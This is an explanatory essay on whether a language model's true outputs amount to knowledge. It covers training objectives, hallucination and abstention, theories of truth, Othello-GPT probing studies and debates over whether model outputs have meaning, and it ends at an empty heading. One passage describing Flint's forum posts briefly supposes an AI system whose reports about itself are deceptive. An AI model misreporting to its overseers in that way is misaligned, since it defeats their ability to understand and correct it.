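# Correspondence with reality as a test of useful language model outputs, and how it differs from knowledge

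## The question and the ideas it rests on

A large language model is a computer program that continues text piece by piece. Its reply to a question often contains claims about the world, such as a date, a name or the dose of a medicine. Many of these claims are true, and people act on them. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the program knows any of what it produces.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". The answer is true, and it is useful to a person filling in a form or settling a bet with a friend who thought it was Sydney. The disagreement is over whether saying that the model knows the capital adds anything to this. One possible view is that it adds nothing, since the answer was useful because it agreed with reality, and "knows" is a convenient way of talking about that. The opposite view is that a model can give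 a correct answer without knowing it, and that the difference matters to anyone who means to rely on the next answer.

### How the answer comes about

Language models are artificial neural networks, which consist of many simple calculating units joined by connections with adjustable numerical weights. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a collection of text and code, often trillions of words from websites, books and articles. The result is a probability distribution over text, which means that for any opening, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, the program picks a likely token, appends it, and repeats the calculation on the longer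 text. After "The capital of Australia is", a well-trained model gives "Canberra" a high probability and so usually produces it, although nobody has written a rule about capitals into the model.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write out the quantity that pretraining tries to make small. Let p be the distribution from which the training text comes and q the model's own distribution. The quantity, known as the cross-entropy loss, is

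L(q) = the average, over texts x drawn from p, of −log q(x).

The lower the probability that the model gives a text from the collection, the larger the loss. The formula contains p, q and x, but no term for whether x is true. Suppose that in some corpus, 95 of every 100 sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 5 with "Sydney". The loss is smallest when the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.95 and "Sydney" 0.05. If the proportions were swapped, the best-fitting model would favour "Sydney", even though the capital would still be Canberra. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the same point when it says that the statements in the training text carry no "true/false" labels.

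Models often give the true answer because the likely continuation of a text is often the true one. Most people who write about Australia, for example, name its capital correctly. Kalai and colleagues observe that models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which recur often in the training text. The same procedure does much worse on facts that rarely appear there. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, and requested a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Like the correct answer "Canberra", these dates were short and well formed, and showed no sign of doubt. The same researchers prove that pretraining leads to some errors of this kind even when the training text contains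 no falsehoods.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. In the second stage, post-training, developers train it on selected prompts paired with good replies, and then on people's rankings of alternative replies, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. People's judgements about truth can affect the weights at this stage. A rater who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will rank "Canberra" above "Sydney". But the training signal is the rater's preference, so a mistaken or hurried rater passes errors on to the model. Kalai and colleagues mention several such methods, some using human judges and others using another AI system, and report that they have reduced false outputs, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

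Many systems in use add search or other tools. For example, the program sends a query to a search engine and adds the result to the text it is continuing. The answer "Canberra" may then come more from a web page fetched a second earlier than from the model's weights, and a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell which.

The formula has no term for truth, but it shows only what pretraining rewards. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out what they have come to track. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that predicting tokens is all a model does because pretraining minimises errors in predicting tokens. This inference ignores post-training. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of the system, and by the same reasoning one could describe everything an animal does as reproduction.

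### What truth is, and how anyone finds out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* traces the idea that a true claim agrees with reality from Aristotle to Bertrand Russell, who wrote in 1912 that a belief is true "when there is a corresponding fact" and false when there is none. In the example, the one-word answer "Canberra" makes the claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia, which corresponds to reality if Canberra is in fact the capital. Philosophers disagree about what exactly corresponds to what, but the capital of a country is an easy case.

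Correspondence is a relation between a statement and the world. The ancient commentator Philoponus compared truth to the fit of a shoe, which lies neither in the shoe nor in the foot. Studying the word "Canberra", or the fluency of the sentence around it, doesn't establish that the word fits, because that also depends on facts about Australia.

All of this concerns the definition of truth, which is what makes a claim true. A criterion of truth is a test for finding out whether a claim is true. An old objection to the correspondence theory confuses the two. According to the objection, if truth is agreement with reality, we could know something only by stepping outside our own minds and comparing our thoughts with the world. Since nobody can do that, the theory would make knowledge impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an analogy. Water is H2O, but people knew that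 the Nile contained water long before anyone knew any chemistry, and a person who wonders whether the liquid in a glass is water can taste it or ask somebody reliable. In the same way, a person can find out whether Canberra is the capital without comparing a sentence with a fact, by checking an atlas or the Australian government's website, or by asking an Australian. Each of these is a criterion, and each can fail. The atlas might contain a misprint, for example, but that wouldn't change which city is the capital.

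Not every philosopher has separated the test of truth from its definition. *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts Brand Blanshard's 1939 argument from one to the other. Blanshard held that we test a belief by seeing whether it coheres with our other beliefs. If truth were correspondence, he argued, coherence could not be the test, since a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might fail to match the world. He concluded that truth is not correspondence. Nicholas Rescher was among the critics of this argument, and it does seem to ask too much of a test. It requires a test that guarantees truth, whereas most of the tests people use, including the atlas, only provide good evidence. One quick way to check a language model is to ask the same question in twenty wordings and see whether the answers agree. Agreement may be good evidence, and how good is an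 empirical matter, but a model could answer "Sydney" all twenty times and still be wrong.

### What "knows" would add

On the traditional analysis, a person knows something when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) gives the example of Mary, who thinks there are five oranges on the table because she has counted them. If there are five, she knows it. If she had guessed five without looking, she would have been right but would not have known it. Since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, most philosophers have thought that knowledge requires a further condition, because a true and justified belief can still be right by luck.

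On this analysis, truth is one condition of knowledge, and correspondence with reality supplies it. Correspondence is therefore part of knowledge. The bystander who says that the model "knows" the Canberra answer also claims that the model believes it and is justified in believing it, and these further claims are the ones in dispute. Does a language model have anything that deserves to be called belief? If so, would its justification be the training text, a web page it has just fetched, or an explanation it can produce when asked?

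Computer scientists have often used "know" in a weaker sense. Fierro and colleagues trace one influential usage to a 2019 paper by Petroni and others, who counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __". On that usage, "the model knows it" means only that the model got it right. But the same model may fill that gap with Berlin and then complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called __" with Hamburg, which leaves it unclear whether the model knows the capital. Fierro and colleagues set out five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, including justified true belief, and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists. The two professions preferred different definitions. Some of the disagreement over whether models know things is therefore about what the word means, though probably not all of it, because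 people who settled on justified true belief would still have to decide whether models have beliefs.

A position between the two usages drops belief and keeps justification. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a preprint on the epistemic faults of language models, denies that models have beliefs but proposes to judge their outputs as claims that readers will take to be justified. In its example, a model with no access to tracking data produces the sentence "Your package arrives Tuesday". If the package does arrive on Tuesday, the sentence corresponded to reality, even though nothing available to the system supported it. If this lack of support is a defect, a test of correspondence alone does not detect it.

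Tools do not automatically remove the defect. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) applies the traditional analysis to AI agents, which are systems built around a language model that can act through software tools. It argues that common designs do not clearly distinguish what a tool has observed from what a model has generated. Suppose an agent receives the word "Canberra" from a tool. If the tool looked it up in a government record, the agent has some evidence for the answer. If the tool passed the question to a second language model, the agent has one more generated answer that looks like a lookup result.

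### Valid outputs, errors and abstentions

Truth is too narrow a standard for judging everything a model writes. A greeting is neither true nor false, and "I don't know" makes no claim about the subject of the question, yet either may be the right output. Kalai and colleagues therefore divide all plausible texts into two non-overlapping sets, valid texts and errors, without trying to settle every borderline case. An earlier version of their paper lists "There are 2 D's in LADDER" and "I don't know Zdan's birthday" as valid, and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" as errors. For a factual question, a valid output is either a true answer or an honest abstention, meaning a reply that declines to answer.

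In this report, a hallucination is an error in which the model presents a plausible false statement as fact. "Sydney" would be a hallucination, while the misspelt greeting is only an error. Some researchers instead use the term for any output without a basis in the training text or the prompt, which would include a lucky guess at a birthday even though it was true.

Counting abstentions as valid changes how models compare. OpenAI published results for two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. o4-mini has a slightly higher share of correct answers but a much lower share of valid outputs, at 25% against 74%. Validity doesn't measure usefulness, because a program that answered every question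 with "I don't know" would produce only valid outputs and still be useless.

### Two questions

The example raises two questions. The first is whether useful correspondence differs from knowledge, that is, whether the bystander who uses the word "knows" has claimed something more, and whether that addition makes any difference. The second is how anyone, or the model itself, could pick out the valid outputs from the rest. The two are easy to confuse because people ask both when they wonder whether to trust a model.

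Whether language models can know things and how to tell which of their outputs are true are largely separate questions. If every philosopher agreed that models can know things, a person reading a new reply would be no better able to tell whether it was right. A simple program with a table of the world's capitals could separate "Canberra" from "Sydney" without error, but that wouldn't settle the argument about knowledge. The two questions meet at justification, since a sign that reliably marked true answers would be a natural candidate for what justifies them. The answer "3 July" came with no such sign, and Kalai and his colleagues could tell at once that it was wrong only because the question was about Kalai's own birthday.

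## What it means for an output to correspond to reality

People use the word "correspondence" for two relations between a language model and the world. In the first, a claim the model makes matches the facts, as when it answers "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital. In the second, the numbers inside the network have the same structure as some part of the world, much as a street plan has the structure of a town. A model can have either without the other. A program that looks up capitals in a table gives true answers but contains no map of Australia, and a network with a good internal map may still produce a false sentence.

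### True claims

The usual starting point is Aristotle's formula in the *Metaphysics* that it is true to say of what is that it is, and false to say of what is that it is not. Canberra is the capital of Australia, so anyone who asserts this speaks truly and anyone who denies it speaks falsely. The formula requires only that things be as the speaker describes them, and does not mention facts, copies or pictures.

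Early in the twentieth century, Bertrand Russell and Ludwig Wittgenstein wanted a fuller account of correspondence. They held that the world contains facts as well as objects. Canberra and Australia are objects, and Canberra's being the capital of Australia is a fact. The claim that Canberra is the capital of Australia is true because its parts stand for these objects and the fact combines them in the same way. This explains truth, but it requires some odd facts. "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is also true, and it is hard to say what part of the world it matches. Russell accepted negative facts, but many philosophers have found them hard to believe in.

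Mácha (2026), in *Language Without Propositions*, applies the fact-based version to language models. He describes their hallucinations as factual statements without corresponding facts and attributes them to how models represent meaning. He argues that models attach meaning to tokens, whereas truth and falsity belong to whole propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France. He calls this the truth representation problem. He treats it as independent of the lack of true/false labels in the training text, which he calls the truth source problem, so a model that represented propositions perfectly would still need a source of true ones. Mácha proposes that developers represent simple propositions directly in the lists of numbers on which a model operates. His criticism concerns how the model works internally, and he allows that a sentence produced without any regard for truth may happen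 to be true.

In 1933 the logician Alfred Tarski set a condition that any definition of truth for a language should meet. It should imply every sentence of this form:

"Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true if and only if Canberra is the capital of Australia.

The left side mentions a sentence, and the right side uses it to talk about Australia. This looks trivial only because both sides are in English. If the sentence on the left were in French, the right side would have to translate it. The schema therefore works only if the sentence already means something. It also needs a restriction, because a sentence such as "This sentence is false" would be true if and only if it was false. Tarski avoided this by requiring that truth for one language be defined in a second, richer language.

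Deflationists hold that the schema's instances are all there is to truth. Gottlob Frege had already noticed in 1918 that "It is true that I smell the scent of violets" has the same content as "I smell the scent of violets". Paul Horwich, a leading defender of the view, thinks "true" is useful mainly because it lets people endorse claims without listing them, as in "Everything the model told me about Australia was true". Correspondence theorists object that the schema is symmetric, so it misses that truth depends on the world and not the other way round. If the Australian parliament made Sydney the capital, the sentence about Canberra would become false, but rewriting the sentence would not move the capital. A deflationist can accept this asymmetry and add that facts about Australia are enough to explain it.

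The dispute matters for metaphysics but makes little difference to judging an output. A follower of Russell and a follower of Horwich would both check the answer "Canberra" by finding out which city is the capital of Australia.

### Maps inside the model

Othello-GPT is an early example of structural correspondence. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the discs they trap. Whether a move is legal depends on where the other discs lie. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on sequences of moves to predict a legal next move. It learned to produce legal moves very reliably, although they gave it neither the rules nor any picture of a board.

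It might have done so by picking up surface statistics about which moves tend to follow which. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the alternative with a story about an Othello player who hears calls from outside the game. The calls nearly always name legal next moves. The player then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that exactly matches the current position, and would very naturally conclude that the caller keeps track of the board.

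Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board in the network using probes, which are small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing input. They trained 64 probes, one for each square, to tell whether the square was black, white or blank. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, did poorly, but probes with two layers recovered the board with high accuracy. The activations therefore contained the information, but the network might not have used it. To test this, the researchers altered the activations to represent a different position, and the predicted moves changed accordingly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the internal board helps to cause the output.

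The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify squares as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that the network instead represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so its code for a black disc changes with every move. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe could read the board. Nanda and colleagues also trained a probe on a network with random weights as a baseline, since equal success there would have meant that the probe was working out the board itself rather than reading it from the trained network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the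 research as a whole suggests that the network updates its representation of the board and then works out the legal moves from it.

Most of this research used small models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticised the earlier probing and repeated the experiment with seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It used tools for matching word meanings across languages to compare the models' internal representations. It presents the results as more direct evidence that models can learn the board from the moves.

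Othello is an unusually favourable case, though. The network's input is the moves, which completely determine the position, and a game lasts at most 60 moves. The text used to train a general language model does not determine the state of the world in that way. For example, a model trained on every newspaper up to last month still lacks this morning's election result.

*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes two ways in which general models lose track of larger worlds. One is compounding error, where small mistakes at each step push the predicted course of events further from any that could happen. If a model predicted each step correctly 98% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get 50 steps in a row right only about 36% of the time. The other is state aliasing, where different real situations have nearly the same internal representation. A model that represented two similar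 hotel rooms in the same way might confuse what had happened in each, with no sign of the confusion in the text.

*World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models used as simulators become substantially less accurate as the simulations get longer. Short simulations can still be useful. The survey describes WebDreamer, a system that uses a language model to predict in words what would happen after each possible action on a website before choosing one. WebDreamer did substantially better than systems that only reacted to the current page.

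*World Agent* (September 2026) tested eight models on keeping a simulated world running. In one track, the models had to turn the events of a continuing story into correct changes to an explicit record of the world, while respecting causes and the order of events. In another, they had to predict developments from partial observations and act towards a goal. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed structure they had built into the world in advance, and all eight models scored lowest on checking causal relations. This suggests that some of the coherence people see in such systems comes from the scaffolding around the model.

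An accurate description of the world may not help anyone decide what to do. *CivWorldBench* (October 2026), a benchmark of eleven models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, measures how well models predict what will happen in simulated worlds with several agents. It is also designed to find out, as a separate research question, whether those predictions improve an agent's decisions.

### Whether an output makes a claim at all

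Tarski's schema applies only to sentences that mean something. Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the sentences a model produces do not. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions and related attitudes.
- Language models lack these intentions and attitudes.
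- The outputs of language models therefore have no meaning.

If a language model's answer "Canberra" makes no claim that could agree or disagree with reality, it is neither true nor false in itself.

They support the requirement of intentions with cases in which the words leave the meaning open. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is in fact a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else can see this. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, even though her words have another reading on which they are true. What she meant seems to decide the matter. Similarly, "Malik is quite tall" may be true of a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall, if the speaker means tall for his age. (For the average height of a five-year-old, the two philosophers cite ChatGPT.)

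Hattangadi and Schoubye's general argument goes beyond ambiguity. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and infinitely many possible languages could assign them meanings. A speaker who uses English words with their English meanings must therefore have some attitudes that tie her use to the conventions of English. The argument requires only implicit beliefs and implicit intentions, not conscious thoughts. Hattangadi and Schoubye explain implicit beliefs as internal units that correspond to the parts of some system and vary with those parts' properties, and implicit intentions as connections from such internal representations to behaviour.

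They give several reasons to think language models lack even implicit beliefs. A model receives text as numbered tokens, which often don't match the units of meaning in a language. The same type of network can process images, brain scans or protein data, and nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for words. Developers train the model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it had would be about statistical relations between tokens. When Sita tells someone how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on beliefs about the subway, whereas a model has only associations between strings.

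This seems to be the weaker half of the argument. The claim that "bat" has the same vector in every context is true only of the input vector, which each layer of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) then adjusts based on the surrounding words. The inference from how a model was trained to what its implicit beliefs are about resembles the redescription fallacy, and Othello-GPT counts against it. That model was trained only to predict tokens, yet it has internal units that correspond to the squares of a board and affect which move it outputs. By Hattangadi and Schoubye's definitions, this looks more like an implicit belief about a board than one about statistics. They could fairly answer that tracking 64 squares falls far short of having implicit beliefs about what English words mean.

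Other philosophers have argued against requiring intentions. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, the history of a word can fix what it refers to. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. She has said something false about Peano, even though she had never heard of him before and her only belief about him is wrong (Gödel proved it). Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model is in a similar position, since its training text consists of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". Hattangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. Saul Kripke, whose work this approach draws on, made the same point with the example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark.

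Cappelen and Dever explain reference without appealing to intentions. They propose that a name in a system refers to the dominant causal source of the information the system associates with it. On this view, a model's "Peano" refers to Peano because he is the main source of what people have written under that name. Hattangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer were the dominant source of that name in the training text, a model telling another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. They add that causal relations are everywhere and most effects do not represent their causes.

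Piantadosi and Hill appeal to the relations among words. A system that correctly infers "A and B" from its two parts, and each part from "A and B", might mean *and* by "and", whatever else it lacks. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that an electrical circuit can follow the same pattern with voltages in place of truth values, so the pattern alone does not determine that it is about propositions.

Lederman and Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but produces meaningful copies of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Hattangadi and Schoubye accept that the copies are meaningful, because the machine preserves a text that Carson wrote with certain intentions. To show that models are different, they imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but gives its words very different meanings. If its members produced text with the same statistics as ours, a model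 trained on that text would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on ours, so the model is not sensitive to meaning. But a photocopier isn't sensitive to meaning either, since it would make the same copy of *Silent Spring* whatever the words meant, so this insensitivity can't be what makes an output meaningless. A better reason to distinguish the two is that a copier preserves one author's text, while a model composes sentences that perhaps nobody has written before.

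Hattangadi and Schoubye also concede that people often gain true beliefs and new knowledge by interpreting model outputs. Readers treat an output as if a competent speaker of English had written it, and so give it what the two philosophers call ersatz meaning. An ant that happened to trace "A bat is stuck in the window" in the sand would have asserted nothing, but a passer-by would still read the sentence. If a user asks whether any mammals can fly and a model replies that a bat is a mammal with this ability, the user naturally takes "bat" to mean the animal, since the reply would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. Hattangadi and Schoubye leave open what kind of knowledge the user gains, since on their view the user has not received testimony from anyone.

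Both sides can therefore agree that an output is true or false under a reader's interpretation. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) formalize this in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. They argue that models have no direct access to the world and rely on text that people have already connected to it. Let W be the set of possible worlds, or ways things might be. A proposition P is the set of worlds in W where things are a certain way, and it is true if the actual world, w*, belongs to P. An output is a string of tokens until a user interprets it as one or more propositions. When a user reads "Canberra" as the answer to the question about Australia, P is the set of worlds in which Canberra is Australia's capital.

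Floridi and colleagues also separate truth from support. For a person in situation h, let P_human(h) contain the propositions that an ideally careful reader could draw from reliable human sources, and let P_AI(h) contain those that a user ascribes to the model's output. The output passes their test when

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

that is, when every proposition in the output also has the support of the sources. They use "hallucination" for any failure of this test, and so belong with the researchers who count a lucky guess as one even when it is true. If all the reliable atlases contained the same misprint, an output that repeated it would pass the test and be false. Only membership of w* in P amounts to correspondence with reality.

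The truth of an output depends on its interpretation, so an evaluator has to settle the interpretation before checking the facts. "There is something in the boot" may be true for a British reader with luggage in the car and false for a Canadian with an empty boot by the door. If the evaluator could choose any possible language after seeing the facts, every output would be true in some language.

### When correspondence is too cheap

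Structural correspondence raises the same difficulty, because what matches what depends on the choice of code. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of posts on an AI safety research forum, Flint (2021) asked what it means, at the level of physics, for knowledge to accumulate in some region of a closed system. He wanted a test that would work on the inside of a machine. It would show, for example, whether a robot vacuum cleaner had built up a sophisticated model of human psychology, even if the robot's own reports were deceptive.

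Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, rejects resemblance as a definition of correspondence. As a ship's crew maps a coast, their drawing comes to look more and more like the coastline, but a computer could store the same map as zeros and ones, which look nothing like a coast. Similarly, nobody looking at Othello-GPT's activations would see a board.

Mutual information removes the need for resemblance. It measures how much one learns about one thing by examining another, in any code. For a region R and its environment E,

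I(R; E) = H(R) + H(E) − H(R, E),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If an object is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, finding it takes three yes-or-no questions. A note that correctly says which half of the row it is in saves one question, so the note and the position share one bit. The computer file now qualifies, but so does an ordinary rock. Light that has bounced off the surrounding objects strikes the rock and disturbs its electrons, so its microscopic state carries a great deal of information about what has been going on nearby.

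Flint next restricts the information to a digital layer. Engineers group the many arrangements of electrons in a memory cell into "high" and "low", and can predict what a computer will do next from these groups alone. The zeros and ones form a digital layer, but the traces in the rock don't. On this definition, knowledge accumulates when the states of a digital layer come to carry more information about the world. A video camera that records constantly is a counterexample, because it would accumulate far more knowledge than a person, although the person is much better at building models and acting on them. Turning the footage into a compact model wouldn't add knowledge by this measure, because processing a recording can't add information about the world that the recording lacked.

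*Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) suggests a fourth definition, which measures knowledge by how closely a system's performance has become tied to the actual state of its surroundings. For example, a self-driving go-kart uses a camera to plan for an approaching right turn. If someone swapped the turn for a left one at the last moment, the go-kart would handle it worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along, because it has already prepared to go right. A cruder go-kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall would do equally well in both cases, even if a hard drive recorded all its sensor data. This handles the camera case but fails on the ship. If the ship sinks before anyone uses the map, no action ever depended on the map, so by this definition no knowledge accumulated on board, even though a visitor would have seen an accurate map taking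 shape.

Some readers of the series did not accept the counterexamples. A commenter called Pattern saw no great problem with the ship, since it had simply acquired information and then lost it. Flint agreed, but said the action-based definition could not accommodate this view. Another commenter, duck_master, accepted that the rock knows about human affairs, since the information is in it. Flint replied that he was looking for information in a form ready for action. duck_master then proposed that knowledge is actionable when its representation is simple enough for an agent to act on easily. A computer that stored only cryptographic hashes of its observations (short codes that are practically impossible to reverse) would hold information about the world that nobody could use.

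Chris_Leong, another commenter, thought that a thing contains knowledge only relative to a way of interpreting it, and doubted that knowledge has a neat definition independent of any goal. Flint accepted that goals matter but asked whether there was really no objective difference between an ordinary rock from space and an alien artefact inscribed with deep truths that any intelligent species could decode.

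One answer is that the difference is how much decoding is needed. A reader of *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* pointed out that a sailor can use a map almost at once, whereas someone with only a data recorder would first have to compute the shape of the route. This difference exists whether or not anyone uses the map or the recorder, so it also applies to the map on the sunken ship, but it is hard to measure. Chloe Thompson suggested comparing the length of the shortest program that produces a fact with the length of the shortest program that does so when given the map. She soon noticed that this leaves out how long the program takes to run, and a long running time may be what makes the rock useless.

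Flint's counterexamples undermine the idea that a system is useful because its state corresponds to the state of the world. If correspondence requires only that some decoder could recover the facts, almost everything has it, including many things that are no use to anyone. The counterexamples don't threaten the idea that a claim is true when things are as it describes them, because something like a rock makes no claims.

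In the Othello experiments, the list of moves already contains all the information about the board, because the moves determine the position. Othello-GPT cannot add to that information, but it converts the list into a representation from which the legal moves are easier to compute. Similarly, the word "Canberra" contains far less information about the world than the trillions of words a model was trained on, but it is more useful to a person filling in a form, who can copy it down without searching through the training text.

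## How far correspondence explains usefulness

Dana wants to see the Australian parliament and asks a language model which city it is in. The model answers "Canberra", and she takes a train there and finds the building. If parliament had been in Sydney, the same answer would have sent her to the wrong city. A natural explanation of her success is that the answer was true, and some philosophers have based theories of belief on this kind of explanation. It covers much of what people ask models, but some false outputs are useful and many true ones aren't.

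### Why acting on a true claim tends to work

In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. He thought one could say that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous, and mean only that it behaves in this way. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous, but otherwise the chicken misses a meal. Ramsey suggested that a belief of this simple kind is true when the actions that make it up are useful.

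In 1990 J. T. Whyte developed the idea into a theory called success semantics. A belief combines with a desire to cause an action, and according to Whyte the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that such actions fulfil the desires behind them. Dana took the train because she believed parliament was in Canberra and wanted to visit it. With other desires, the same belief would lead her to address a letter to Canberra or bet on Canberra against a friend, and these actions would also succeed if parliament is there. The theory has to cover every desire a belief might combine with, because a false belief can serve one of them by chance. A quiz contestant who thought parliament was in Sydney would still win the point if the quizmaster's card had the same mistake.

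True beliefs don't guarantee success. Dana's train might have broken down even though everything she believed was true. Robert Brandom made this sort of objection in 1994, arguing that however many true beliefs people have, an obstacle they have never thought about can still make them fail. Errors can also cancel out. If Dana thinks the guided tour starts at two when it starts at three, and her watch is an hour slow, she will arrive on time. These cases count against defining truth in terms of success. They are much less of a problem for the weaker claim that actions based on true beliefs succeed more often, since trains break down whatever the passengers believe, and errors rarely cancel out exactly.

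The weaker claim is enough to explain why the answer helped. Ramsey and Whyte used success to explain truth, but the explanation can also run in the other direction, with truth taken as given. Dana's belief guided the action, so the model only had to give a true answer. The same explanation would work for a printed guidebook, and Plato said much the same of a traveller who has only a correct opinion about the road to Larissa.

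### Useful falsehoods

Newtonian mechanics is strictly false, because relativity and quantum theory contradict it. Engineers still use it because its errors are usually tiny. At about 11 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of a spacecraft leaving for the Moon, the relativistic correction to momentum is less than one part in a billion. Engineers do have to correct for relativity in satellite navigation, because the clocks on GPS satellites gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and light travels more than 11 kilometres in that time.

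Scientists deliberately include falsehoods in idealised models. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. Real molecules take up space and attract one another, but the law still accurately predicts that halving the volume of a sample of air at a constant temperature will roughly double its pressure.

In both cases people act on a weaker claim than the theory itself. An engineer may need a spacecraft to pass within a kilometre of a certain point, and her claim that it will can be true even though the laws she used to calculate its path are false. A false theory can therefore be useful because many of the claims that follow from it are true once they include a margin of error. The acceptable margin depends on the task. If someone in Denver asks a model at what temperature water boils, the answer "100 °C" is about five degrees too high because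 of the altitude. That answer is good enough for cooking pasta but useless for calibrating a thermometer.

Much of what people ask language models for makes no claim. A bedtime story about a dragon can be useful without describing anything real, and a draft letter to a landlord is useful if the tenant can send it after changing a few lines. Truth still matters for some details, such as the amount of rent stated in the letter. But correspondence doesn't explain why one draft is clearer or more tactful than another, so a general account of useful outputs would need other standards for clarity and tact.

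A wrong idea sometimes leads to a right one. In 1856 the chemist William Perkin tried to make quinine, a malaria drug, from a compound whose atoms seemed to add up to the right formula. The plan could not have worked, because it ignored how the atoms are arranged, but when he repeated the experiment with a different starting material he found a purple dye that made him rich. A false claim from a language model can help in a similar way. Suppose a model blames a program's crash on a missing file. The programmer looks for the file, finds it, and notices that the folder's name is misspelt in the program. Without the model's suggestion, she might have searched for another hour. The suggestion helped because it led her to look in the right place, where she could see that it was wrong and find the real error. If she had created a new file without checking, the suggestion would not have helped her.

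### If usefulness is all that matters

Useful falsehoods have encouraged some philosophers to put usefulness first. William James wrote in *Pragmatism* (1907) that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". He held that calling a belief useful because it is true means exactly the same as calling it true because it is useful. Bertrand Russell objected that believing in Santa Claus works very well but does not bring him into existence. He also pointed out that it is far easier to find out whether popes have always been infallible than whether the effects of believing so are good on the whole. James had a partial defence, because he meant what is expedient in the long run, and a belief in Santa Claus rarely lasts that long.

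Even with this defence, James's view leaves out the ordinary explanation of Dana's trip, which depends on where the parliament is. If "true" just means "useful in the long run", then saying that the answer helped her because it was true only means that it helped her because answers like it help.

Instrumentalists say that scientific theories are tools for prediction, without changing the meaning of "true". Andreas Osiander gave an early statement of this view in the unsigned preface he added to Copernicus's book in 1543. He wrote that astronomical hypotheses need not be true, or even probable, as long as the calculations fit the observations. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen defended a related but more careful view. He argued that science aims at theories that are right about everything observable, and that a scientist can accept such a theory without believing its claims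 about unobservable things such as electrons.

Realists reply that this leaves the success of theories unexplained. Hilary Putnam wrote in 1975 that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Van Fraassen answered that scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the remaining ones succeed. But this explains only why the theories we still have are successful, not what makes a particular theory's next prediction come out right. Larry Laudan pointed out in 1981 that theories about things that don't exist, such as the ether that was supposed to carry light, had also been successful. Many realists now claim only that successful theories, or the parts responsible for their success, are approximately true.

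Developers of language models also select, keeping the versions that do well on tests. That would explain why the model Dana used is often right, but not why she found the parliament when she acted on this answer. The dispute about electrons makes little difference here, because van Fraassen accepts that claims about observable things, such as the location of a parliament, are true or false in the ordinary way. He calls a theory successful when its claims about such things are true, so his position also relies on correspondence wherever people act on what they can see.

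### True outputs that nobody can use

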